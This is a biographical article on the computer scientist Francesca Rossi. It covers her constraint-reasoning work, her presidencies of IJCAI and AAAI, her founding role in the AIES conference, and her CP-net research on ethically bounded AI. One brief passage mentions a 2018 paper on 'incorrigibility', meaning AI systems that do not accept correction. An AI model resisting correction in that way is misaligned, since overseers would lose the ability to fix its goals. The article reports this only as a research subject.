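# Francesca Rossi and the place of ethics in the AI research community

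## From constraint reasoning to the presidencies of IJCAI and AAAI

Francesca Rossi (born 1962) is an Italian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and its ethics. She is an IBM Fellow, a senior technical rank, and in 2026 her title is IBM Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, according to her SNF Nostos speaker profile, *Francesca Rossi*. She has been president of two of the main AI research organizations, the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). She also helped start the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

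Rossi studied computer science at the University of Pisa, where she earned her master's degree in 1986 and her doctorate in 1993. She taught there until 1998, then moved to the University of Padova and became a full professor in 2001. She spent the 2014–2015 academic year as a fellow of Harvard University's Radcliffe Institute. In 2015 she joined IBM's T.J. Watson research laboratory in New York, at first on leave from Padova.

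Rossi's influence on the field can't be judged from her presidencies of IJCAI and AAAI alone. Both societies were large before she led them, and interest in AI ethics grew in many places during the same years. One has to look at particular decisions and ask who made them and whether someone else would have made them anyway.

### Constraints, preferences and moral questions

Rossi became known for her work on constraint reasoning. A constraint problem has a set of variables, a range of values for each variable, and constraints that rule out certain combinations of values. In an exam timetable, the variables are the exams and the values are the time slots. One constraint is that two exams cannot share a slot if any student takes both. The programmer writes down the constraints, and a general-purpose program called a solver searches for an assignment that meets them all. In an interview with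 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019), Rossi said the method is powerful because people can concentrate on stating the problem and leave the solving to the machine.

Many real problems have no assignment that meets every condition. Soft constraints handle this by giving each combination of values a penalty instead of simply allowing or forbidding it, and the solver looks for the assignment with the lowest total. Giving a student two exams on one day might add 1 point, and holding an exam on a Saturday might add 5. These penalties represent people's preferences.

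When several people are involved, someone must also decide how to combine their preferences. Computational social choice, another of Rossi's subjects, studies voting and other group decisions as algorithms. Suppose three people rank three options. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative. A designer who picks a voting rule for such cases is therefore deciding how to treat people who disagree.

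In ethics, a strict constraint can express a prohibition, and a soft one can express a value that may give way to a weightier one. Rossi set out a research plan along these lines in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. She proposed to write basic ethical "laws" as constraints and to add further constraints, ranked by priority, that could depend on context. A "conflict resolution engine" would settle clashes between them. When outcomes were uncertain, the system would keep the risk of breaking an ethical law below a limit. It would also check people's preferences against safety requirements and moral principles before acting on them, whereas older methods simply combined the preferences.

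None of this machinery supplies the laws themselves. Somebody has to choose them, and a computer scientist has no special authority to do so.

Rossi traces her turn to ethics to her fellowship at Radcliffe more than to her mathematical work. On the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024), she recalled that Radcliffe brings together about 50 fellows a year from the sciences, arts and humanities, and that she was the only computer scientist among them. The staff pushed the fellows to spend time with one another, and she said she began to think there about AI's effects on society as well as its technical side. She gave IBM much the same explanation for its 2020 profile of her. During her fellowship year she also joined the advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, and afterwards she chose to join IBM rather than return to her professorship. In Conn's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), she praised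 a conference on beneficial AI for its mix of disciplines, "not just AI people".

These are recollections, and two of them date from well after she had become IBM's public face on AI ethics. They do fit the dates, though. Her known posts in AI ethics begin around 2015, when she had already been president of IJCAI for most of a term. IJCAI had therefore picked a specialist in constraints and preferences who had little or no public record in ethics.

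### What the presidents can decide

IJCAI organizes one of the oldest general AI conferences, which has the same name. AAAI, whose first president took office in 1979, is a scientific society with individual members. It publishes a magazine and holds a large annual conference and several smaller meetings.

Conferences matter more in computer science than in most disciplines, because researchers publish much of their best work there and employers give credit for it. Rossi told ACM that conferences issue an open call for papers, then use peer review to select the best work, which others can quickly build on. When the call includes a subject, papers on it are likely to get reviewers who know it. Young researchers can then work on that subject and still present themselves as AI researchers. If the call leaves out ethics, a paper on it depends on the goodwill of reviewers who specialize in other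 subjects.

The presidents share this gatekeeping role with others. At IJCAI, the president heads the Board of Trustees for two years, while other people serve as conference chair and programme chair of each meeting, according to IJCAI's *Current Trustees*.

AAAI's bylaws are more explicit. They make the president the principal executive officer, who presides over meetings and has a say in who chairs the standing committees. The president can also set up a committee to study an issue if the other senior officers consent. But the society's powers belong to its Executive Council, which includes twelve councillors elected by the members. A separate Conference Committee plans and runs the conferences, and the Council elects its chair. As a charity, AAAI may not devote a substantial part of its work to influencing legislation. A president who cares about ethics can therefore convene people, commission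 studies and speak in public, but cannot order the conference to accept more papers on ethics.

### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

Rossi was a trustee of IJCAI from 2009 to 2017, programme chair of its 2013 conference and president from 2013 to 2015, according to IJCAI's *Former Trustees serving on the Executive Committee*. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2015 conference in Buenos Aires and succeeded her as president.

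At that conference, on 28 July 2015, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They meant weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who match a description. The definition excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans choose their targets.

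Their main argument was that if one major power pressed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow. The weapons need no rare materials, they wrote, so they would become cheap and common and reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. The signatories also appealed to professional interest. Chemists and biologists had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and AI researchers likewise had reason to fear a public backlash if others used their field for killing.

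When the letter was launched, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed it, according to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*. Max Tegmark is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which helped to organise the letter. A later count reached 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. By 2018 more than 3,700 researchers had signed, according to Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*.

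Ganascia and colleagues shared the signatories' unease but thought the scientific case was weak. They pointed out that the definition of an autonomous weapon was shortened from one by the US Department of Defense, which also covers systems that a human supervises and can override. They doubted the signatories' claim that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". They also argued that if people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war in photographs, a machine cannot learn to do so from the same photographs. Military leaders, they added, were already discussing a ban.

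The signatories seem to have been closer to the truth on feasibility. In a report for AAAI (2025), Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that autonomous weapons "have arrived in force" in warfare, citing the drone war in Ukraine. Russell is not a neutral judge of a letter he announced, and the arrival of such weapons does not prove that they can tell soldiers from civilians. No ban has followed. The Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials were still calling on states in September 2026 to begin negotiating a binding instrument.

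Rossi signed the letter as president of IJCAI and as co-chair of AAAI's committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues, but there is no sign that she wrote it. Researchers could see from her signature that the serving head of a major society thought it appropriate for the profession to speak on the subject. Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories, so her endorsement was not rare, and the letter would almost certainly have appeared without her. It is unknown whether she helped to bring the announcement to IJCAI.

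### Offices at AAAI

The AAAI committee is harder to assess. Biographical notes from CERN (*Rossi, Francesca*) and XPRIZE mention that Rossi co-chaired it, but there seems to be no public account of what it did, and no report, recommendation or rule that can be credited to it. The post is evidence that AAAI had an ethics body by July 2015 and that colleagues trusted her with it, but not that the committee had any effect. AAAI now has a standing post of Ethics Chair, held by Susan Epstein of the City University of New York, but its connection with the earlier committee is unclear.

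AAAI was interested in AI's effects on society before Rossi became its president. Under its bylaws, the society's purpose is to promote both research in AI and the "responsible use" of AI. In 2008–2009, while Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president, AAAI ran a presidential panel on AI's long-term influence on society. Rossi's term as an elected councillor ended in 2016.

In 2020 she was general chair of the AAAI conference, which drew more than 4,000 scientists by IBM's count. A general chair oversees the whole event, while programme chairs normally handle paper selection.

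Members of AAAI elect a president-elect, who becomes president after two years and then serves as past president. Rossi became president in July 2022 (AAAI, 2022). AAAI's list of past officers dates her presidency from 2022 to 2025, and she used the same dates when she signed the society's 2025 report, though some biographies give 2024 as the end of her term. Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon succeeded her. As past president, she now chairs the committees for awards, fellows and nominations, which gives her some influence over whom the society honours and who stands for office.

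While president, Rossi told ACM ByteCast that AAAI asks authors who submit to its conference to include a section on their work's possible ethical implications. The aim was to make researchers think about social effects during their research. She described this as the society's practice and did not claim to have introduced it. It is unclear how much weight reviewers give these sections. In the 2025 report, Conitzer and Russell still listed as an open question whether reviewers need training to assess impact statements consistently.

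### The 2025 presidential panel

Rossi's clearest personal contribution to AAAI is the report on the future of AI research, which she announced at the 2025 conference as outgoing president. She chose 24 researchers for the panel, chaired it and wrote the report's introduction. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, the members held monthly calls and one full-day meeting and covered 17 topics, including reasoning, hardware and geopolitics.

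The panel was eminent and fairly close to Rossi's own professional circles. Seven of its 24 members had been presidents of AAAI, and three (Christian Bessiere, Eugene Freuder and Alan Mackworth) are leading figures in constraint reasoning. Horvitz came from Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano from Sony, but no member listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Outside contributors, including Yoshua Bengio and Google's Peter Norvig, helped with particular chapters.

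AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses. About 20% of the respondents were students, and 53% were in North America. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave corporate research. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, so the results for each topic come from people interested enough to answer.

Conitzer and Russell chaired the chapter on ethics and safety. They reject the common view that "ethics" research is about present harms, such as discrimination, and "safety" research is about future catastrophe. A self-driving car that hits pedestrians is a present safety problem, and building a machine with a significant chance of wiping out humanity would be morally wrong. They trace the split partly to the field's history. After several periods of inflated promises and lost funding, AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about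 the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took it up instead. As AI systems grow more capable, the two sets of concerns increasingly overlap, and Conitzer and Russell think society lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with either.

The survey answers on ethics and safety point the same way:

| View or choice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Topic relevant or very relevant to own research | 67.5% |
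| Misinformation among the most pressing ethical challenges | 75% |
| Privacy | 58.75% |
| Responsibility | 49.38% |
| Multidisciplinary approaches important for AI safety | 85.5% |
| Education as a key strategy | 74.38% |
| Technical research | 71.88% |
| Regulation | 60.62% |
| Researchers on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate better | 55.63% |
| Joint conferences effective for collaboration | 76.25% |

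Most of these percentages are consistent with 160 people having answered, which would be about a third of all respondents. They describe the part of AAAI's community that was already interested in ethics, and are weak evidence about the majority who skipped the questions.

The most widely reported result concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches human ability at all kinds of tasks. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current AI models would lead to AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* noted that, on another question, about 77% put systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. The 76% figure records what a mostly academic group believed before the spring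 of 2025. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and few of the respondents were building the largest ones. This progress dates the 77% figure less, because that question was about priorities.

Some stocktaking of the field would probably have happened under another president, though with a different panel, since Rossi chose the members. She and the panel settled the structure and main topics together, so the decision to give ethics and safety its own chapter was shared. The arguments in that chapter are Conitzer and Russell's. Earlier AAAI presidents had organised broadly similar work: Horvitz had his panel, and Yolanda Gil, president from 2018 to 2020, worked with members on a 20-year roadmap for AI research. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps to set research agendas, was gathering views at the same time as Rossi's panel, partly from AAAI's own fellows. It presented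 the result, CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), as a complement to the AAAI report. The follow-up to Rossi's report has been modest. In December 2025 members of the team began a series of video discussions, starting with AGI, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

### Ethics and alignment tracks

A track is a section of a conference with its own call for papers and often its own reviewers. If Rossi had created the tracks on ethics or alignment at IJCAI and AAAI, that would be strong evidence of lasting influence, because a track continues to accept papers after its founder leaves.

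No available evidence connects Rossi with the decision to open an ethics or alignment track at IJCAI or AAAI, though she did co-chair a special track on "AI for good" at IJCAI in 2022. Under AAAI's bylaws, the Conference Committee and the people it works with make such decisions, and IJCAI's programme chair changes with each meeting. She may have argued for the tracks in private, as many others could have done. Her introduction to the 2025 report described ethics and safety as central themes at all the major AI conferences, including some she had never run.

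## The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society

Rossi's role in founding AIES is much better documented than any part she played in the tracks at IJCAI and AAAI. The conference has met every year since February 2018. Rossi was a programme chair of the first meeting and chaired the whole conference in 2023.

In her 2019 interview with ACM, Rossi said the founders thought AI ethics lacked a scientific conference where experts from all the relevant disciplines could present their work and learn from one another. Conferences speed up research, she explained, but each usually serves one discipline, and AI ethics also needs sociologists, psychologists, philosophers and economists.

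Before the conference was founded, AAAI had hosted workshops called "AI, Ethics, and Society" at its 2016 and 2017 meetings. Workshops are smaller than conferences, and employers give less credit for papers presented at them. The founders added the standing of a full conference, with its own proceedings and reviewers from several fields.

### A design for several disciplines

SIGAI, ACM's special interest group on AI, announced the conference in September 2017. In the call for papers, included in SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), the organisers asked for work on fairness, trust, law and employment, and also on value alignment (making an AI system's behaviour agree with human values, norms or preferences), "human-level AI" and "controlling AI".

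Economists and philosophers, unlike computer scientists, usually want to publish in journals, and many journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. AIES therefore let authors publish a one-page abstract with a link to the full paper, which they could then submit to a journal. Few took up the offer. dblp, an online index of computer science publications, lists 57 papers in the main section of the AIES 2018 proceedings, and only four are a single page long. Rossi wrote one of the four with Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable. Otherwise the organisers followed the customs of computer science, asking for six-page papers in AAAI's format about six weeks after the announcement.

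According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), each of the four programme chairs was responsible for one area. Rossi covered AI; Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, covered jobs; Gary Marchant of Arizona State University covered law; and Huw Price of Cambridge covered philosophy. Each chair could recruit reviewers who knew the standards of the chair's own field.

The timetable also made speakers talk to each other. In each one-hour session, four authors spoke for ten minutes each and then sat on a panel together for 20 minutes. Furman, the economist, chaired the sessions on value alignment and on bias, so computer scientists had to answer questions from a moderator outside their field.

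The disciplines got unequal time, however. Of the eight paper sessions, four were on AI, two on law, two on philosophy and none on jobs. Economics appeared mainly through an invited talk on automation by Richard Freeman of Harvard, with Furman as discussant.

### The first meeting

The conference took place in New Orleans on 2 and 3 February 2018, just before AAAI's own conference. The evening before, the organisers held a public panel at Tulane University on the arrival and consequences of superhuman intelligence.

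Rossi told ACM that the meeting had more than 250 participants, 61 presentations and five invited talks. *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a short report in SIGAI's newsletter, says the event sold out, with over 300 registrations. Both figures can be right if some registrants did not attend. The organisers also gave 20 students, chosen from 65 applicants, free registration and travel grants, and had them present posters.

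The invited speakers came from varied backgrounds. Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT described the Moral Machine, an online game about the dilemmas of self-driving cars, which had collected 40 million decisions from 3 million people. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union asked whether the law could keep pace with AI. The philosopher Patrick Lin spoke about cases in which good values do not settle what a machine should do, and the Buddhist monk Tenzin Priyadarshi spoke about empathy.

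Four of the papers show how much ground one day covered:

- Ryan Carey examined "incorrigibility", a machine's failure to accept correction, in systems that learn their goals from people.
- Lucas Dixon and four colleagues presented ways to measure and reduce unintended bias in programs that classify text.
- Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed a global approach to regulating AI.
- Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the risks of an international race for AI, and of talking about AI as a race.

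The talks on these papers all took place in the same room on 2 February 2018, with no other talks at the same time. Dixon's session began as soon as Carey's ended, so anyone who stayed for two hours heard about both subjects. Researchers would now usually call Carey's subject AI safety and Dixon's AI ethics, and many people who work on one rarely attend meetings about the other.

### Founders and sponsors

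Rossi founded the conference with four other computer scientists on the steering committee: Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, Sven Koenig of the University of Southern California and Bobby Schnabel of the University of Colorado Boulder. Kambhampati represented AAAI and Koenig represented SIGAI. Having only computer scientists on the committee was an odd choice for a conference that aimed to bring disciplines together. By 2023 the committee had added the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, according to AIES's *Steering Committee* (2023).

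In 2018 Rossi was the only person on both the steering committee and the list of programme chairs. She therefore helped set up the conference and choose its first papers, which makes her one of its most active founders. It is less clear whether the conference was her idea. She told ACM that AAAI and ACM "immediately supported this idea", but did not say who had proposed it.

The sponsors of the first meeting included companies and organisations concerned with the risk of catastrophe:

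- IBM Research, where Rossi worked
- DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit of Google's AI company
- the accounting firm PwC
- the Future of Life Institute, which Rossi advised
- the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival
- Tulane University.

Rossi's ties to IBM and the Future of Life Institute probably made it easier to raise money, although other founders may have approached the two organisations. Google, Facebook, Amazon, the Partnership on AI and the US National Science Foundation joined the sponsors a year later, according to AIES's *Program Guide* (2019). That year's programme still included criticism of companies, and the best student paper award went to Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini for studying what happened after researchers publicly named commercial AI products with biased performance.

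The second meeting also shows that the design did not depend on Rossi. Conitzer, Hadfield, Vallor and the economist Andrew McAfee of MIT replaced the first four programme chairs. The new chairs grouped most sessions by theme, such as "Rights and Principles" or "Measurement and Justice", rather than by discipline, as the first chairs had. A lawyer and a computer scientist working on the same problem could now appear in the same session.

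### Growth and separation from AAAI

AIES grew slowly for five years and then very fast. The figures for submissions and acceptances come from AIES (2025):

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 162 | 61 | 38% |
| 2019 | 220 | 70 | 32% |
| 2020 | 211 | 71 | 34% |
| 2021 | 278 | 106 | 38% |
| 2022 | 235 | 79 | 34% |
| 2023 | 237 | 68 | 29% |
| 2024 | 468 | 150 | 32% |
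| 2025 | 748 | 238 | 32% |

Submissions in 2023 were only 46% above the 2018 level. Over the next two years they more than tripled, and the 2024 and 2025 meetings account for almost half of all the papers that AIES accepted in its first eight years. The most likely cause is the spread of ChatGPT and similar systems from late 2022, which led researchers in many fields to study AI's social effects. The way the founders set up the conference would not explain a jump in its seventh year. The chairs of the 2025 meeting rejected more papers than in any previous year and called their selection the most competitive so far, but the acceptance rate had been lower in 2023.

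AIES met alongside AAAI for the last time in 2020, in New York, when Rossi was general chair of the AAAI conference. In 2021 it took place online in May, three months after AAAI's meeting. It is unclear who decided to separate the conferences, or why. The pandemic had moved both online by then, which may have made the separation easier.

Rossi was conference chair in 2023, when AIES met in Montréal from 8 to 10 August, separately from AAAI's conference in February. In her welcome message in AIES (2023), she wrote that AI's ethical consequences called for "deep multi-disciplinary socio-technical reflection". Four programme co-chairs designed the scientific content: the computer scientist Sanmay Das, the philosopher Alex John London, the sociologist Jenny Davis and Kay Firth-Butterfield of the World Economic Forum. Rossi therefore had less direct influence over the papers than in 2018, although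 she still sat on the steering committee, which convenes the conference each year.

People close to Rossi still helped run the conference in 2025. Kush Varshney, a colleague at IBM Research, chaired that year's meeting in Madrid with the philosopher Theodore Lechterman of IE University, and her co-author Mattei was one of three programme co-chairs. The leaders of the 2026 meeting, in Malmö from 12 to 14 October, came from elsewhere. AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) lists Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson of Umeå University as conference co-chairs, and Aylin Caliskan, S. Matthew Liao and Daniel Schiff as programme co-chairs. Rossi is not on the list. The conference's continuation without her in a leading annual post is better evidence of a lasting institution than her own chairmanship.

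AAAI staff still do much of the organising for AIES, and AAAI's press now publishes the proceedings, which ACM published in 2018. AAAI (2026) describes AIES as one of its flagship conferences, while the 2025 programme chairs wrote that it had become a "full-fledged, independent conference".

Holding the conference separately from AAAI's made it harder for researchers in other areas of AI to attend. The organisers of the first meeting placed it just before AAAI's conference to highlight the overlap between the two. A specialist in planning or computer vision who was already going to New Orleans could come two days early and hear what philosophers and lawyers thought of the field. The same person would now have to make a separate trip and pay a separate fee, and few people do that for a subject they don't work on.

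The growth in submissions does not show that AIES still reaches AI researchers outside ethics, because people who submit papers are already interested in the subject. Computer scientists still contribute technical work, including 2026 papers on fairness in logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and on the decline in quality when models learn from artificial data. But only attendance figures by discipline would show how many people came from outside AI ethics. Separating from the AAAI conference probably helped AIES as a meeting for specialists, with three full days and the freedom to choose its own hosts, but weakened it as a way to reach other AI researchers. AAAI's request that authors discuss the ethical implications of their papers now reaches more of those researchers than a separate conference is likely to.

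### AIES and FAccT

Another new conference on these questions, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), then called FAT*, first met in New York three weeks after the AIES meeting in New Orleans. It grew out of workshops on fairness in machine learning that began in 2014, so its founders started with a particular set of problems, such as whether an algorithm for lending or sentencing treats groups equally, and drew in other disciplines to work on them, whereas the AIES founders started with a list of disciplines and a much wider range of topics.

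Early FAccT papers reflect that narrower origin. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) analyses 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021 by labelling them by hand, detecting recurring topics with software and mapping the citations between them. Fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics, although accountability became more common over time.

FAccT has since broadened. Its programme chairs wrote in FAccT (2026) that they were committed to a "big tent" of disciplines. They let authors present work without publishing it in the proceedings, much as AIES had offered the one-page abstract in 2017. FAccT received 985 submissions in 2026, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325. The largest group of accepted papers, 115, was about evaluation, and 78 were about people's experiences and interactions with AI systems. Law and policy had 30 papers, as did "normative foundations", the category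 closest to philosophy. AIES was almost as large in 2025, with 748 submissions.

Birhane and colleagues (2022) compared the two conferences in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They classified papers from the first four years of each, roughly 320 from AIES and 210 from FAccT. They called a paper "concrete" if it dealt with actual systems and the people they affect, rather than only abstract ethical problems. They called it "agnostic" if it did not discuss how AI harms some groups more than others.

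| Year | Concrete, AIES | Concrete, FAccT | Agnostic, AIES | Agnostic, FAccT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 12% |
| 2019 | 51% | 49% | 61% | 32% |
| 2020 | 32% | 68% | 39% | 28% |
| 2021 | 64% | 54% | 34% | 22% |
| All four years | 47.6% | 58% | 50% | 25% |

Over the whole period, AIES authors wrote more abstractly than FAccT authors and paid less attention to unequal harm. Birhane and colleagues treat this as a fault, but it may partly result from the choice of topics. AIES had invited papers on questions such as whether a machine will accept correction, and someone writing about that has little reason to discuss which groups suffer most. The FAccT figures for 2018 are also uncertain, since they rest on about 16 papers.

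AIES and FAccT were becoming more alike. The share of agnostic papers at AIES halved in three years, and by 2021 AIES had a higher share of concrete papers than FAccT.

The 2026 programme shows the same trend. *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?* (Smith, 2026) lists six paper sessions: bias and discrimination, work and education, law and accountability, health and care, auditing and evaluation, and generative AI and human vulnerability. Most would fit easily at FAccT. None was devoted to value alignment, the subject of the conference's first paper session in 2018. Alignment still appears in the proceedings (AAAI, 2026), though, which include a paper on personalising AI "to align with the better you" and another on AI agents that flood government services with requests.

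Researchers disagree about whether to class AIES as a venue for AI ethics alone or for ethics and safety together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) treats all 1,775 papers published at AIES and FAccT since 2018 as the literature of AI ethics. It compares them with 1,780 papers on AI safety, collected from laboratories, individual researchers and an existing dataset because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Under this method, Carey's paper on machines that resist correction counts as ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of co-authorship at twelve conferences, instead groups AIES with FAccT and a meeting on secure and trustworthy machine learning as conferences specific to ethics and safety.

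Without AIES, papers on bias, transparency and accountability could still have gone to FAccT, another peer-reviewed conference held the same month. Papers on value alignment, the moral status of machines or an AI race would have been harder to place, because FAccT's early programmes concentrated on fairness and general AI conferences had few reviewers from philosophy or law. Someone might have turned AAAI's workshops into a conference a year or two later, since the 162 submissions that arrived within weeks of the 2017 announcement suggest there was demand. Rossi and the other founders therefore made the most difference in the first few years, and for the subjects that have since become less prominent at AIES.

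## Research with Nicholas Mattei, Andrea Loreggia and others

Rossi also did research on value alignment, most regularly with Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable. She and her co-authors tried to express moral limits in the formal language that AI researchers already used for preferences. The four presented their method in the value alignment session at AIES 2018.

### The group and its funding

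The early project brought in other disciplines. In *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (2017), Rossi named four research partners: Venable, the psychologist Joshua Greene of Harvard, the philosopher John Tasioulas of King's College London and the roboticist Brian Williams of MIT. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues argued that people and machines will often have to agree on common decisions. The paper won a Blue Sky Award at AAAI 2016. The Future of Life Institute probably funded this work, since it published Rossi's research plan and hosts her slides on the project, but the slides list no funder or amount.

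Loreggia was a postdoctoral researcher at Padova, Rossi's university, on the project she led. This post is the clearest evidence of mentoring in the group. By 2020 he had moved to the European University Institute in Italy.

Mattei was Rossi's colleague at IBM Research and later moved to Tulane University. He had published with Rossi and Venable by 2013, two years before Rossi joined IBM. Venable was already an established researcher at Tulane when the project began, and had written a 2011 book on preferences with Rossi and Toby Walsh.

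Mattei and Venable also worked on ethics without Rossi. In 2017 AAAI's magazine published an article on ethics in AI courses by Mattei, Judy Goldsmith, Sven Koenig, Benjamin Kuipers and Walsh. Venable taught a course on ethics for AI at Tulane in 2016.

Mattei, Loreggia and Venable all helped run the first AIES meeting. AIES lists Mattei as student programme chair, which put him in charge of the programme for the 20 funded students. Loreggia sat on Mattei's ten-member committee and reviewed papers, and Venable organised the public event at Tulane.

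### Measuring the distance between preferences and ethics

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a compact way to record preferences among options with several features. It consists of statements such as "I prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat", each of which assumes that the options are otherwise equal. One option is better than another if changing one feature at a time leads from the first to the second, and each change is for the worse according to these statements. If no such series of changes exists in either direction, the CP-net does not rank the two options.

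Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, reasoned that ethical principles, like preferences, rank possible decisions by priority, so a CP-net might represent them too. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable had already begun looking for compact models of this kind in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*. In slides for a 2016 talk, Rossi proposed merging a moral CP-net with a preference CP-net and always giving priority to the moral one. In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), she, Loreggia, Mattei and Venable let people depart somewhat from the ethical ranking.

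The method has four steps:

1. The designer records a person's preferences in one CP-net and an ethical ranking of the same options in another.
2. The system measures the distance between the two rankings.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, the person gets their first choice.
4. If it is above the threshold, the system moves down the person's own ranking until it finds an option close enough to the ethical ranking. A separate threshold defines "close enough".

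Suppose a driver decides whether to wear a seat belt and whether to speed. The driver prefers wearing a belt and prefers speeding. The ethical CP-net also favours the belt, but favours keeping to the speed limit. Neither feature depends on the other. There are four options, which make six pairs:

| Pair of options | Driver's choice | Ethical choice | Adds to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt and speeding, or belt and limit | Belt and speeding | Belt and limit | 1 |
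| No belt and speeding, or no belt and limit | No belt and speeding | No belt and limit | 1 |
| Belt and speeding, or no belt and speeding | Belt and speeding | Belt and speeding | 0 |
| Belt and limit, or no belt and limit | Belt and limit | Belt and limit | 0 |
| Belt and speeding, or no belt and limit | Belt and speeding | Unranked | 0.5 |
| Belt and limit, or no belt and speeding | Unranked | Belt and limit | 0.5 |

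The distance is 3. Dividing by six, the number of pairs that at least one CP-net ranks, gives 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018) introduced the penalty for a pair that only one CP-net ranks in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*. They allow any value from 0.5 up to but not including 1, and use 0.5 in their experiments. With a lower value, the direct distance between two rankings could be longer than a route through a third, so the measure would not be a proper distance.

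If the designer sets the threshold at 0.3, the system rejects the driver's first choice, to wear a belt and speed. It moves down to wearing a belt and keeping to the speed limit, the first choice in the ethical ranking. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.6, the driver may speed.

### Approximating the distance

The computation needed for an exact comparison grows quickly, because each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of options. Nine features give 512 options and 130,816 pairs. Twenty give more than a million options and about 550 billion pairs. Loreggia and colleagues conjectured that no efficient exact method exists, and designed two approximations that work from the CP-nets' statements without listing every option.

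One approximation, O-CPD, puts the features in a fixed order and uses it to turn each partial ranking into a complete list, the way a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then second. It then calculates the share of pairs that the two lists rank in opposite ways. In the driving example, the exact distance is 0.5, but O-CPD gives 0.33 if the seat belt comes first in the order and 0.67 if speed does.

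The other approximation, I-CPD, needs no fixed order. It counts the pairs that each conflicting statement reverses directly, then divides the total by the number that would be reversed if every statement conflicted. For the driver this gives two out of four, or 0.5, which in this case is the exact value.

Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations on randomly generated CP-nets with two to nine features, 1,000 for each size. With nine features, the exact calculation took about 33 seconds and the approximations took 0.027 seconds. When judging which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, O-CPD was wrong about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%. In *CPMetric* (2018), Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues later trained a neural network to estimate the distance. It was faster and more accurate than I-CPD on CP-nets with three to seven features.

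The team used random CP-nets because they lacked real ones. The error rates therefore show that the shortcuts work mathematically, but not how well they would perform on actual people's preferences and moral views. In the AIES paper, the four researchers reported that following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, judged by the person's own preferences. This does not show that the decisions are ethical, because the only moral standard in the system is the CP-net that the designer supplied.

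The distance also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. With ten independent yes/no features and a disagreement about one, I-CPD is 0.1 both when that feature is a car's colour and when it is whether the car stops at red lights. O-CPD gives more weight to features that come early in the order, and a disagreement about the first feature makes the distance at least 0.5. A designer could therefore put the morally important features first, but choosing that order is a moral judgement, even though it looks like a technical setting.

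A CP-net with independent features also cannot record that one feature matters more than another. In the driving example, the ethical CP-net does not determine whether speeding with a seat belt on is worse than keeping to the limit without one. Rossi and Mattei acknowledged that CP-nets have limited expressive power and asked whether richer logics could replace them.

### Limits learned from examples

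Often nobody can write down the ethical ranking in advance, so Rossi and Mattei described a second approach, in which the system learns its limits from examples. They used the term "ethically bounded AI" for both kinds of system, which can choose how to reach their goals but only within moral limits.

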